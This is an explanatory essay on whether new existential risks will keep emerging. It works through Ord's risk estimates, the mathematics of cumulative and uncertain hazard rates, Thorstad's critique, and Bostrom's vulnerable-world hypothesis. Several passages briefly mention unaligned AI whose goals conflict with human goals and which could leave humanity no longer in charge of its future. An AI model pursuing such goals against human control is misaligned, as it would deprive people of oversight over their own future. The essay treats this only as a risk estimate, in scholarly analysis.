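# Whether new existential risks would keep emerging and make long-term survival unlikely

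## What the claim says and where it came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently destroy most of what humanity could have become. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2000, a small academic field has tried to work out how likely such a catastrophe is and how to prevent it, focusing mostly on the present century. The persistent-risk claim is that, even if humanity survives this century, future technologies will keep creating new dangers for as long as there is a technological civilisation, until one of them ends it. The more optimistic view is that the danger may pass.

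The claim has three parts:

1. New existential risks keep emerging, because future technologies and activities create them.
2. These risks are hard to reduce.
3. Together they make an existential catastrophe likely at some point over a long future.

People tend to confuse whether new risks keep emerging with whether risks are hard to reduce, but the two are separable. For example, a family that lives in the same house for generations might buy a new electrical appliance every year, each of which brings a new way of starting a fire. If a circuit breaker and a smoke alarm deal with nearly all of them, new hazards keep emerging but are easy to reduce. If the family instead buys nothing, but the chimney has a crack that no builder can reach, that hazard is hard to reduce even though nothing new has emerged.

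Whether the house eventually burns down is a separate question. If the crack has a 1 percent chance of starting a fire each year, the chance of at least one fire in a century is about 63 percent, even with no new hazards. The chance is the same for an easily mended crack that nobody mends. New appliances that nobody can make safer could also keep arriving and add little risk, if each is a tenth as dangerous as the one before. If the first has a one in a thousand chance of starting a fire, the total for an endless series is about one in nine hundred. So even a good argument that new technologies will bring new dangers does not by itself show that humanity is doomed.

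### The terms

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but a world government that permanently stopped technological progress and used surveillance to make revolt impossible would also qualify, even if everyone survived. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, in Bostrom's view, because humanity as a whole could recover.

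Probability here means probability given what people know. Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic explosion, in 1945, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because nobody could rule it out at the time.

Natural risks, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, come from outside human activity. Human-made risks, often called anthropogenic in the literature, include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A novel risk is an existential risk that does not exist yet and that a future technology or activity would create. A risk that existed before people discovered it, such as an asteroid impact, is not novel. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and only in 1980 proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs, as the philosopher Toby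 Ord recounts in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

That distinction matters because humanity's long survival limits how high natural risk can be, including risk from natural dangers that nobody has discovered. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 percent per century, the odds of lasting that long would have been around one in 500 million, so the true figure must be much lower. Ord puts it at about one in 10,000 per century. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that gives an upper limit of one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has weak points early humans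 lacked, so the early record may understate today's risk. Bostrom adds that only survivors are around to examine the record. Neither objection does much to support the persistent-risk claim, which concerns dangers that humans create. Humanity's long survival is not evidence that those risks are low, because nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century and novel risks have no record at all.

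Per-century risk, which statisticians would call a hazard rate, is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century, assuming humanity has survived to the start of it. Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point over a long period. Two futures with the same risk in the first century can have very different cumulative risks. A constant per-century risk of one in six gives a cumulative risk of about 84 percent over ten centuries. If the risk is one in six in the first century and one in 10,000 in each of the other nine, the cumulative risk is just under 17 percent.

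Existential risks also differ in whether humanity faces them repeatedly or once. A state risk recurs in each period for as long as some condition lasts. For example, while large nuclear arsenals are on alert, an accidental war is possible every year. A transition risk arises once, when a new technology arrives or some other change takes place, as with the 1945 atomic bomb test. Ord treats the arrival of AI more intelligent than humans in a similar way. He estimates about a 50 percent chance that it happens within a hundred years and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future, which gives a total risk of about 10 percent.

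Cumulative risk can become high either through one dangerous condition that never ends or through a long series of short transitions. The persistent-risk claim seems to depend mostly on the series of transitions, since it is about risks that keep emerging. But a transition can also leave behind a state risk, as the invention of the atomic bomb did.

### From Sagan to Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the subject its best-known image in the 1990s. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds: life evolves, then intelligence, then technology, which gives its inventors the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Ord summarises Sagan's view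 of the problem as humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom.

In Sagan's passage, the perils end for those who survive them. The time of perils hypothesis, named after this passage, is the view that existential risk is high now but that, if humanity survives, it will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. It is the main rival of the persistent-risk claim, and most well-known writers on existential risk have favoured something like it.

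Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four classes, from sudden extinction to a gradual erosion of everything people value, and each class includes an entry for something unforeseen. Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined all the significant risks, since future science might well reveal new ways of destroying the world. This is an early form of the idea that new risks keep emerging, but allowing for unlisted dangers is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will never stop coming. Bostrom also called it "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. That figure isn't tied to a date, so it is hard to compare with later ones.

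In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British cosmologist Martin Rees gave a 50 percent chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100. His estimate isn't directly comparable to Ord's, because collapse is broader than existential catastrophe and the survivors might rebuild. The Russian roulette comparison now associated with Ord also appears in Rees's book, as the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* points out. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent.

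Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most detailed set of estimates by a single author. "Unaligned" AI, in the first row below, roughly means AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
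| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The row for unforeseen human-made risks is the most relevant to the persistent-risk claim. Ord estimates that dangers nobody has identified are as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as engineered pandemics, and more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war. The "other" row covers dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. In the post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher who writes as MichaelA finds the estimates in both rows surprisingly high relative to the rest of the table, but doesn't propose different numbers.

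MichaelA also doubts Ord's statement that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and suspects that on this subject an error of ten times or more is quite possible. That seems right, especially for unforeseen risks, which have no mechanism to study or past frequency to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that undeveloped technologies are plausibly the greatest direct threat of extinction, but says it is reasonable to treat Ord's numbers as partly guesswork. One in 30 is Ord's careful judgement, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that new risks will appear.

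### What "one in six" covers

Ord's total of one in six covers the hundred years after his book came out, though writers often shorten it to "one in six by 2100". The estimate already assumes that humanity will recognize the dangers and do something about them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure would be about one in three if people carried on mostly ignoring them.

More important for the long run, the estimate covers only one century. Estimating the risk in the year 3000 from it requires a further assumption about how per-century risk changes, and the dispute is entirely about that assumption. Ord expects that the present level of danger can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or fail. In the book, Ord also gives humanity about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open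 to it. Combined with the one in six, this implies about a 60 percent chance of long-run success if humanity gets through the next hundred years. The remaining 40 percent includes futures that are merely disappointing, so it is not an estimate of later catastrophe. Still, Ord evidently does not think that surviving this century guarantees long-run success, and is far from thinking that catastrophe is almost certain.

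The 19 percent estimate from 2008 is close to Ord's one in six, but the two are hardly independent, because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the same Oxford institute. The estimates for individual risks also changed. In the 2008 survey, the median for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) was 5 percent, the same as for superintelligent AI. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a mixed category that he put at 2 percent in total. Since the overall estimate stayed about the same while its parts changed this much, it may partly reflect a general feeling about how worried to be.

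Some estimates are far lower. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast in July 2019 that no humans would be alive at the start of 2100 was 1 percent, though a minority of very worried forecasters raised the mean to 8 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill has put existential risk this century at about 1 percent. Grace and colleagues (2024), whose results ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about AI alone. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is therefore not an outlier among people who work on it, though many of them give lower estimates.

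The estimates also change with events and evidence. Almost four years after the book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that existential risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for a lower path than the worst projections, partly because people had acted, and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made the extreme cases less likely. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of arms control treaties. Of these changes, only the action on emissions shows people reducing a risk, since the better climate science showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared.

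### Thorstad's challenge and why the answer matters

From 2022, Thorstad shifted the argument's focus to later centuries. Many people who think existential risk is very high today also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than, for example, fighting poverty. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile unless risk soon falls to a very low level, and that the case for expecting such a fall is weak. This challenges the time of perils hypothesis but does not go as far as the persistent-risk claim, since one can doubt that humanity is heading for safety without predicting that new dangers will keep emerging.

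The answer matters because the usual case for preventing an existential catastrophe rests largely on the future that would follow, which might last billions of years. Preventing one this century would save everyone alive at the time, whatever happened later. But if every century carries a 20 percent risk, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after surviving this one. On the simplest of Thorstad's models, eliminating this century's risk is then worth one extra century of human existence. The value is vastly greater if humanity is on its way to a lasting safe state, in which the risk per century is so low that the total risk stays small even over a very long future.

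## How risks add up over a long future

Humanity survives a long future only if it survives every century in it, so the chance of lasting n centuries is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If the per-century risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(n). For example, a risk of 20 percent in one century and 10 percent in the next gives a survival chance of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The cumulative risk is 28 percent rather than 30, because a humanity that dies out in the first century never faces the second.

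### When the chance of survival stays above zero

Over an endless series of centuries, this product settles at a positive number if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite and no single century brings certain catastrophe. Otherwise, it shrinks to zero.

The proof uses two facts. The first is that 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. S(n) is therefore never larger than e raised to the power of minus the summed risks, so if the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. The second is that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the summed risks are finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half, so if humanity survives through that century, it has a better than even chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Humanity also has a positive chance of getting that far, since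 only a finite number of centuries come first.

The sum of the risks also matters for finite futures. When the individual risks are small, the probability of survival, S(n), is close to e^(−sum). The chance of survival is therefore about even if the risks add up to 0.7, whether they are spread over ten centuries or ten million. If Ord's estimate of one in six is right, the risk this century is about a quarter of that total.

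The table compares four ways per-century risk might change over time. The last column covers ten million centuries, or a billion years, roughly how long Earth may stay habitable.

| Risk in each century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 10,000 | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 20%, then halving every century | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
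| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, … | 17% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, 1/36, … | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A constant risk of 0.1 percent looks the safest of the four for the first hundred centuries but is the worst after ten thousand. The risk in the second row starts two hundred times higher, but the risks in that row add up to only 0.4, and nearly all the danger falls within the first ten centuries.

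In the third row, the risk in century i is 1/(i + 2), which falls towards zero, but the chance of long-term survival falls to zero too. The chances of getting through each century are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. When these are multiplied, almost everything cancels, leaving a 2/(n + 2) chance of surviving n centuries. By century 9,998 the risk has fallen to one in 10,000, as low as Ord's estimate for all natural risks today, but only about one civilisation in 5,000 would have survived. Showing that risk will keep falling, or even that it will eventually approach zero, is therefore not enough to show that long-term survival is likely.

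The fourth row squares the same fractions, and two thirds of civilisations survive forever. The boundary therefore lies between a risk that falls as 1/t, where t is time, and one that falls as 1/t². *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023), a paper on why things that have lasted long tend to last longer, shows exactly where it lies for risks that decline as a power of time. A civilisation facing such a risk has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the risk falls faster than 1/t.

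Even if the risks from all future centuries add up to a finite sum, the chance of surviving forever can be very small. Suppose risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each century instead of by half. The sum is then 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 12 percent. If risk falls by a hundredth of its value each century, the sum is 20 and the chance is less than one in a billion. Someone who expects a lasting safe state therefore has to say how fast risk will fall.

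Growth is one way risk could fall fast enough to allow long-term survival. The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a model in which a growing population, or a growing number of independent groups, makes it ever harder for a disaster to reach everyone. In this model, fast enough growth gives a nonzero chance of surviving indefinitely. The result may fail if disasters grow along with the population, or if disasters in different places are correlated. A weapon that its makers can aim at every group at once would meet both conditions.

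### How low a constant risk must be

If per-century risk never changes, the survival formula becomes (1 − r)^n. An even chance of lasting a billion years then requires a risk of about 7 in 100 million per century. Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, is more than a thousand times higher. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion, even if it eliminated every risk it creates itself. To have a realistic chance of lasting a billion years, it would also have to reduce natural risk far below its current level.

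Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this arithmetic against an argument of Bostrom's. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that Earth could support 10^16 more human lives over the next billion years. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, so even a tiny reduction seems enormously valuable. Thorstad replies that achieving this would take a very large reduction in the risk per century. If risk is constant, even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years requires a per-century risk of about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). If the present risk were 20 percent per century, it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low.

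That reply is right if risk is constant, but it depends heavily on that assumption. S(n) is a product, so a small cut in this century's risk raises the chance of long-run survival by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of surviving all the later centuries. If that later chance is one half, cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million raises the chance of a billion-year future by one in 200 million, with no further effort. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, the same cut adds almost nothing to the chance of long-run survival. Thorstad and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how dangerous later centuries will be than about the arithmetic.

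The same structure limits the gain from removing a single danger. Ord's estimates for the separate risks combine to about 18 percent if the risks are independent. If those estimates held in every century, humanity could expect to survive 4.6 more centuries, and permanently eliminating engineered pandemics would raise that to 5.7. Thorstad applies this point to a 2017 analysis by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They valued a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1 percent, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. In their most favourable case, the programme saved a year of life for 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that it would cost $50 per year of life if the total risk from all sources were 20 percent per century.

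Constant rates also turn up outside philosophy. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1 percent chance per year that humanity would die out, and used this as a discount rate because there might be nobody left to benefit from climate policy. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post replying to Thorstad, calculates that at this rate humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3 percent chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The post accepts the figure for one century as depressingly plausible but rejects the other two estimates of survival as much too low. A constant rate may be a harmless simplification for weighing policies over a century or two, but the very low estimate of survival over 10,000 years is a result of that simplification.

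If the risk per century is constant and known, survival over a billion years is either very unlikely or almost certain unless the risk falls within a fairly narrow band. A risk above about 1 in 2 million per century makes survival less than 1 percent likely, and one below 1 in a billion makes it more than 99 percent likely. If someone thinks humanity has, say, a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, it is more natural to think they are unsure what the rate is than that they believe it lies in this band.

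### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a risk of 10 percent in every century, or safe, with a risk of almost zero. The average risk for the first century is 5 percent, but using that figure for every later century greatly underestimates the chance of long-term survival, as the table shows.

| Centuries survived | Chance of getting this far, using 5% throughout | Correct chance | Probability that the world is dangerous, given survival | Risk in the next century |
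|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

After 100 centuries the dangerous world has almost certainly ended in catastrophe, but the safe world is still there, and it had a 50 percent chance of being the real one. The overall chance of survival is therefore the average of the two worlds' chances of survival, not the chance calculated from their average risk. The first figure can't be lower than the second, because the curve that relates survival to risk bends upwards.

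The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general result for interest rates. Economists give less weight to later benefits by multiplying their value by a discount factor, which shrinks over time like compound interest in reverse. Nobody knows what interest rate to use for benefits centuries away. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed that one should average the discount factors across the possible futures, and that the effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest rate with a nonzero probability.

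In the proof, the effective rate at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates, where each rate's weight is its initial probability multiplied by its discount factor. If a rate is higher than the lowest by d, its weight relative to that of the lowest rate shrinks in proportion to e^(−dt). After enough time, practically all the weight is on the lowest rate, even if that rate was very improbable to begin with.

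Ord points out that a constant hazard rate reduces the chance of survival in the same mathematical way that a constant interest rate reduces a discount factor. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the same reasoning to rewards that may vanish before they are collected. If the person waiting does not know the hazard rate, the apparent rate falls as the delay gets longer.

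Weitzman's result makes a large difference to Stern's figures. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that Stern had overstated the annual risk at least tenfold. Someone who finds 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equally credible should put humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18 percent, whereas the midpoint between the two rates would give only 0.4 percent. But even the lower rate makes a much longer future very unlikely. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about one in 22,000. The mixture leaves half of that, because the higher rate adds almost nothing to the chance of surviving so long.

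The low rate also has to last. Weitzman's argument assumes that each possible future settles down to its own long-run rate. Weitzman notes that if rates instead tend to drift back to a common average, the result can hold for distant centuries but fail for more distant millennia. The equivalent for existential risk would be a civilisation that is very safe most of the time but occasionally faces high risk again. Suppose the risk per century is one in a million in 99 of every 100 centuries and 5 percent in the other one. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 0.6 percent, and nearly all the risk comes from the dangerous centuries. Weitzman's answer for interest rates was that nobody knows the long-run average either, so the argument applies again to the average. The same answer works for existential risk only if one gives some probability to a very low average, with the dangerous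 centuries included.

### What survival reveals

The last two columns of the table show why uncertainty makes risk appear to fall. The risk in each world stays the same, but a humanity that has lasted 50 centuries has good evidence that it was living in the safe world all along.

Some of Thorstad's critics explain this with a sports team. Suppose a forecaster expects a basketball team to win about 30 percent of its games. If the team had exactly a 30 percent chance of winning each game, independent of the others, its chance of winning more than half of an 82-game season would be about one in 20,000. Teams beat forecasts by this much far more often than that, because the forecaster was wrong about how good they were. A team that does win most of its games was probably better than people thought, and will probably keep winning. Similarly, in most of the imaginable futures where humanity is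 still around after 80 centuries, it survived because the risk was low rather than because it was repeatedly lucky.

The post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same objection to converting a one-year forecast into a hundred-year one. If the chance of nuclear war is exactly 1 percent in every year, the chance over a century is 63 percent. But someone who gives 1 percent for this year usually thinks the true rate could be higher or lower, and would lower the estimate after 50 years of peace. If the forecaster gives even odds to an annual risk of 2 percent and one of almost zero, for example, the forecast for this year is still 1 percent, but the chance of war within a century is 43 percent. After 50 peaceful years, the forecast for the next year would be about half a percent.

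The risks in different centuries are correlated, because some of the things that determine them stay the same. The extreme case is a danger that may be physically impossible, such as the ignition of the atmosphere that some people feared the first nuclear test would cause in 1945. Later explosions of the same kind did not carry that risk, because the first test had shown that they would not ignite the atmosphere. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the economist Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial,'" and applies the idea to superintelligent AI, which may turn out to be impossible.

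Ord stresses that this kind of evidence changes only the observer's estimate and does not make anything more robust. A radioactive atom of an unknown type has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however long it has already lasted. Ord shows that an observer's estimate of the remaining lifetime can even grow while the danger is increasing. This happens when the danger rises as a power of time and its scale is unknown, but not when it rises exponentially. If humanity had survived for a very long time, it might therefore reasonably feel safer while its technology was becoming more dangerous.

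This offers little comfort so far, because humanity has faced such risks for only a short time. In the two-world example, eight decades without a catastrophe, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, lower the probability that we live in the dangerous world only from 50 to 48 percent. The falling risk in the table is not an additional reason for hope, because the 50 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries already includes it.

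### Separate threats and a shared unknown

So far the unknown has been a single rate of risk that applies to every century, but the persistent-risk claim is about a succession of different dangers, and surviving one may reveal little about the next. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) consider a civilisation that must survive N independent threats to last a very long time. They assume that the fraction of civilisations that survives each threat is unknown, and treat every fraction from zero to one as equally likely. The average chance of surviving each threat is then one half, and the chance of surviving all of them is 1/2^N. That is 1 in 32 for five threats, about 1 in 1,000 for ten, and about 1 in a million for twenty.

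The answer is very different if a civilisation has the same unknown chance p of surviving each threat, perhaps because p reflects how careful it is. If every value of p is equally likely, the chance of surviving all N threats is the average of p^N, which is 1/(N + 1). That is 1 in 11 for ten threats and 1 in 21 for twenty.

The difference is whether surviving one threat is evidence about the next. With a shared unknown, the chance of surviving the first threat is 1/2. A civilisation that survives it is probably one of the more careful ones, so its chance of surviving the second is 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, and the chance of surviving all N threats is 1/(N + 1). With separate unknowns, surviving one threat is no evidence about any other, so the chance stays at 1/2 each time. The shared version is the same model as Pierre-Simon Laplace's early nineteenth-century example of drawing balls from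 an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white. If every proportion is equally likely at the start, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2).

Real threats probably fall between the shared and separate models. Good government, international trust and a habit of careful testing would help against many dangers, which favours the shared model. How cheap a weapon is and how easily people can defend against it depend on the technology, which favours the separate one. Success against one danger can even make the next one worse. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, borrows the term "progress trap" for an innovation that solves one survival problem and creates another, and gives dependence on fossil fuels as an example. If that were the usual pattern, even 1/2^N could be too optimistic.

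Peacock's paper, which asks why astronomers see no sign of advanced civilisations elsewhere, proposes a third formula. It says that the number of species that survive n threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n. The formula is modelled on Lotka's law, which describes how few scientists publish many papers. Peacock argues that similar patterns appear wherever there are repeated trials with only two outcomes, as in golf tournaments or aerial combat. But repeated trials don't seem to be enough. If every pilot had the same odds in every fight, the number of survivors would fall by the same fraction each time, which is much faster than any inverse power. An inverse power appears when some pilots are lastingly better than others, as in the shared model, or when success breeds success. So although Peacock draws a gloomy conclusion, the formula leaves far more long-term survivors than separate,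 constant odds would. If survivors fall with the square of the number of threats, going from one threat to 100 cuts their number by a factor of 10,000. If species instead had separate even odds of surviving each threat, the factor would be about 6 × 10^29.

Gerig and colleagues also consider the case where the number of threats is unknown, since nobody before the 1930s could have imagined nuclear war. In one of their examples, half of civilisations survive each threat, and the probability of facing N threats falls by a quarter with each additional threat, so the expected number is three. Their formula gives a 0.4 chance of long-run survival, although the paper reports 0.8. The chance is as high as 0.4 because there is a 25 percent chance of facing no threats at all. As with Weitzman's interest rates, the most favourable possibility contributes most to the total.

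Their main argument, however, lowers the estimated chance of survival. If many civilisations lasted a long time and grew enormous, most people who ever lived would be born into one of those, late in its history. People today live in a small, young civilisation, which Gerig and colleagues treat as evidence that few civilisations ever become large. The size of this effect depends on R, the ratio between the populations of long-lived and short-lived civilisations. If R is a million, the chance of surviving a single threat falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent, and the chance of surviving five threats falls from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 5,000. In the example with an unknown number of threats, the chance of survival falls to about 4 in a million if R is a billion.

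This step is much more controversial than the rest of the calculation because it requires people to reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who actually exists. If they should instead reason as if they were chosen from everyone who might have existed, the effect cancels out completely. The three physicists disagree about which assumption is right. The argument does show that being alive now need not be reassuring evidence, but it has no bearing on the simpler point that surviving the next hundred centuries would teach humanity something about its risks.

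### What ignorance cannot supply

Being very unsure about future risk isn't enough to justify expecting a good chance of long-run survival, though Weitzman's result can suggest that it is. Laplace's urn models someone who starts out knowing nothing about the rate, yet under its formula, 1/(n + 2), the chance of survival slowly falls to zero (third row of the first table). The same happens with other ranges of possible rates. Ord shows that if every rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely, the chance of surviving a long time t is about 1/(Kt). With a maximum of 20 percent per century, that is 5 percent after 100 centuries and one in two million after a billion years. The last figure is far higher than a known rate of 10 percent would give, but still negligible.

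An even spread between zero and 20 percent puts hardly any probability on the extremely low rates needed to survive a billion years. Suppose instead that someone doesn't even know the order of magnitude of the risk, and considers a rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 just as likely as one between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million. If the possibilities run from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 billion, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 31 percent. If they stop at 1 in a million, it is less than one in two million. People using any of these spreads could fairly call themselves ignorant about the rate, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than 600,000 because they give different amounts of probability to very low rates. Ord likewise points out that if the rate is certainly above some fixed level, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially and the benefit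 of uncertainty fades.

The chance of surviving for a billion years is therefore roughly the probability that risk will average less than about one in 10 million per century, including the dangerous early centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5 or 10 percent that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement and that 0.5 percent seemed too low. Some of the critics who use Weitzman's argument against Thorstad offer reasons for expecting a low rate of risk, such as technology that could keep policies stable for very long periods. The case for long-term survival depends on those reasons, because the mathematics can't establish how likely a low rate is. A person's estimate of the chance of long-run survival can be no higher than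 about the probability they give to a lasting safe state, whether that is 5 percent or one in a million.

Likewise, someone who argues that risk will persist can be 99 percent sure of catastrophe within a billion years only if they are about 99 percent sure that average risk will stay above that very low level. Small individual dangers could be enough to keep it there. If future technologies produced just one new danger per century, each with a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be about one in 22,000.

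## Why future technology might keep producing new risks

Even very small dangers could rule out a billion-year future if technology kept supplying them. The usual argument that it will do so extrapolates from the recent past, and it has three premises:

1. Most existential risk today comes from technologies that people invented recently or expect to invent soon.
2. People will go on inventing.
3. Later technologies will be more powerful than today's.

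People who accept these premises conclude that later centuries will be at least as dangerous as this one.

Torres (2016) writes in *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* that nature was the only source of existential risk before the first atomic bomb in 1945. Torres's list for this century also includes climate change, loss of biodiversity, biotechnology, nanotechnology, physics experiments and superintelligence. Torres expects the list to keep growing as people develop more dual-use technologies, which can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. Because these technologies are advancing exponentially, Torres wonders about an "existential risk Singularity", in which new ways to destroy humanity would multiply explosively.

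Thorstad (2022) gives a more careful version of this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. People who think existential risk is very high today usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be far more advanced, so the same reasoning suggests that later risk will be even higher. Anyone who expects risk to fall therefore has to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage new technologies. The argument doesn't depend on predicting any particular new risk, but it doesn't apply to people who think today's risk is low.

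Other proponents point out that old threats remain as new ones arrive. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, and even a safe AI system might need permanent protection against misuse. Dangerous technologies also tend to become cheaper and easier to use, as gene editing has. Some proponents guess that today's risk is at most ten times the long-run level. If today's risk is 10 percent per century, the long-run risk is then at least 1 percent, and humanity can expect to last roughly another 8,000 years. That estimate depends almost entirely on the factor of ten, for which there is no data. Even if risk never reaches zero, it might still fall fast enough for humanity to survive in the long term.

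### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

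Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

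The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom treats this as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. It is a weaker claim than the persistent-risk claim, because a single sufficiently dangerous technology would make it true, even if no others followed. Humanity could also recover from many of the events that Bostrom counts as devastation, which include any that kill 15 percent of the world's population or more than halve the world economy for over a decade.

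Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance of drawing a black ball. Suppose, for illustration, that every draw had a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving 100 draws would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. If the risk were 0.01 percent per draw, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 draws.

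These numbers depend on what counts as a draw. Patent offices have granted millions of patents, and if each invention had carried a 1 percent risk, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. A figure like 1 percent makes sense only for rare, major technologies such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. There have been so few of those that surviving them is weak evidence about how dangerous each one was. Five safe draws would be 95 percent likely if each carried a 1 percent risk, and still 59 percent likely if each carried a 10 percent risk.

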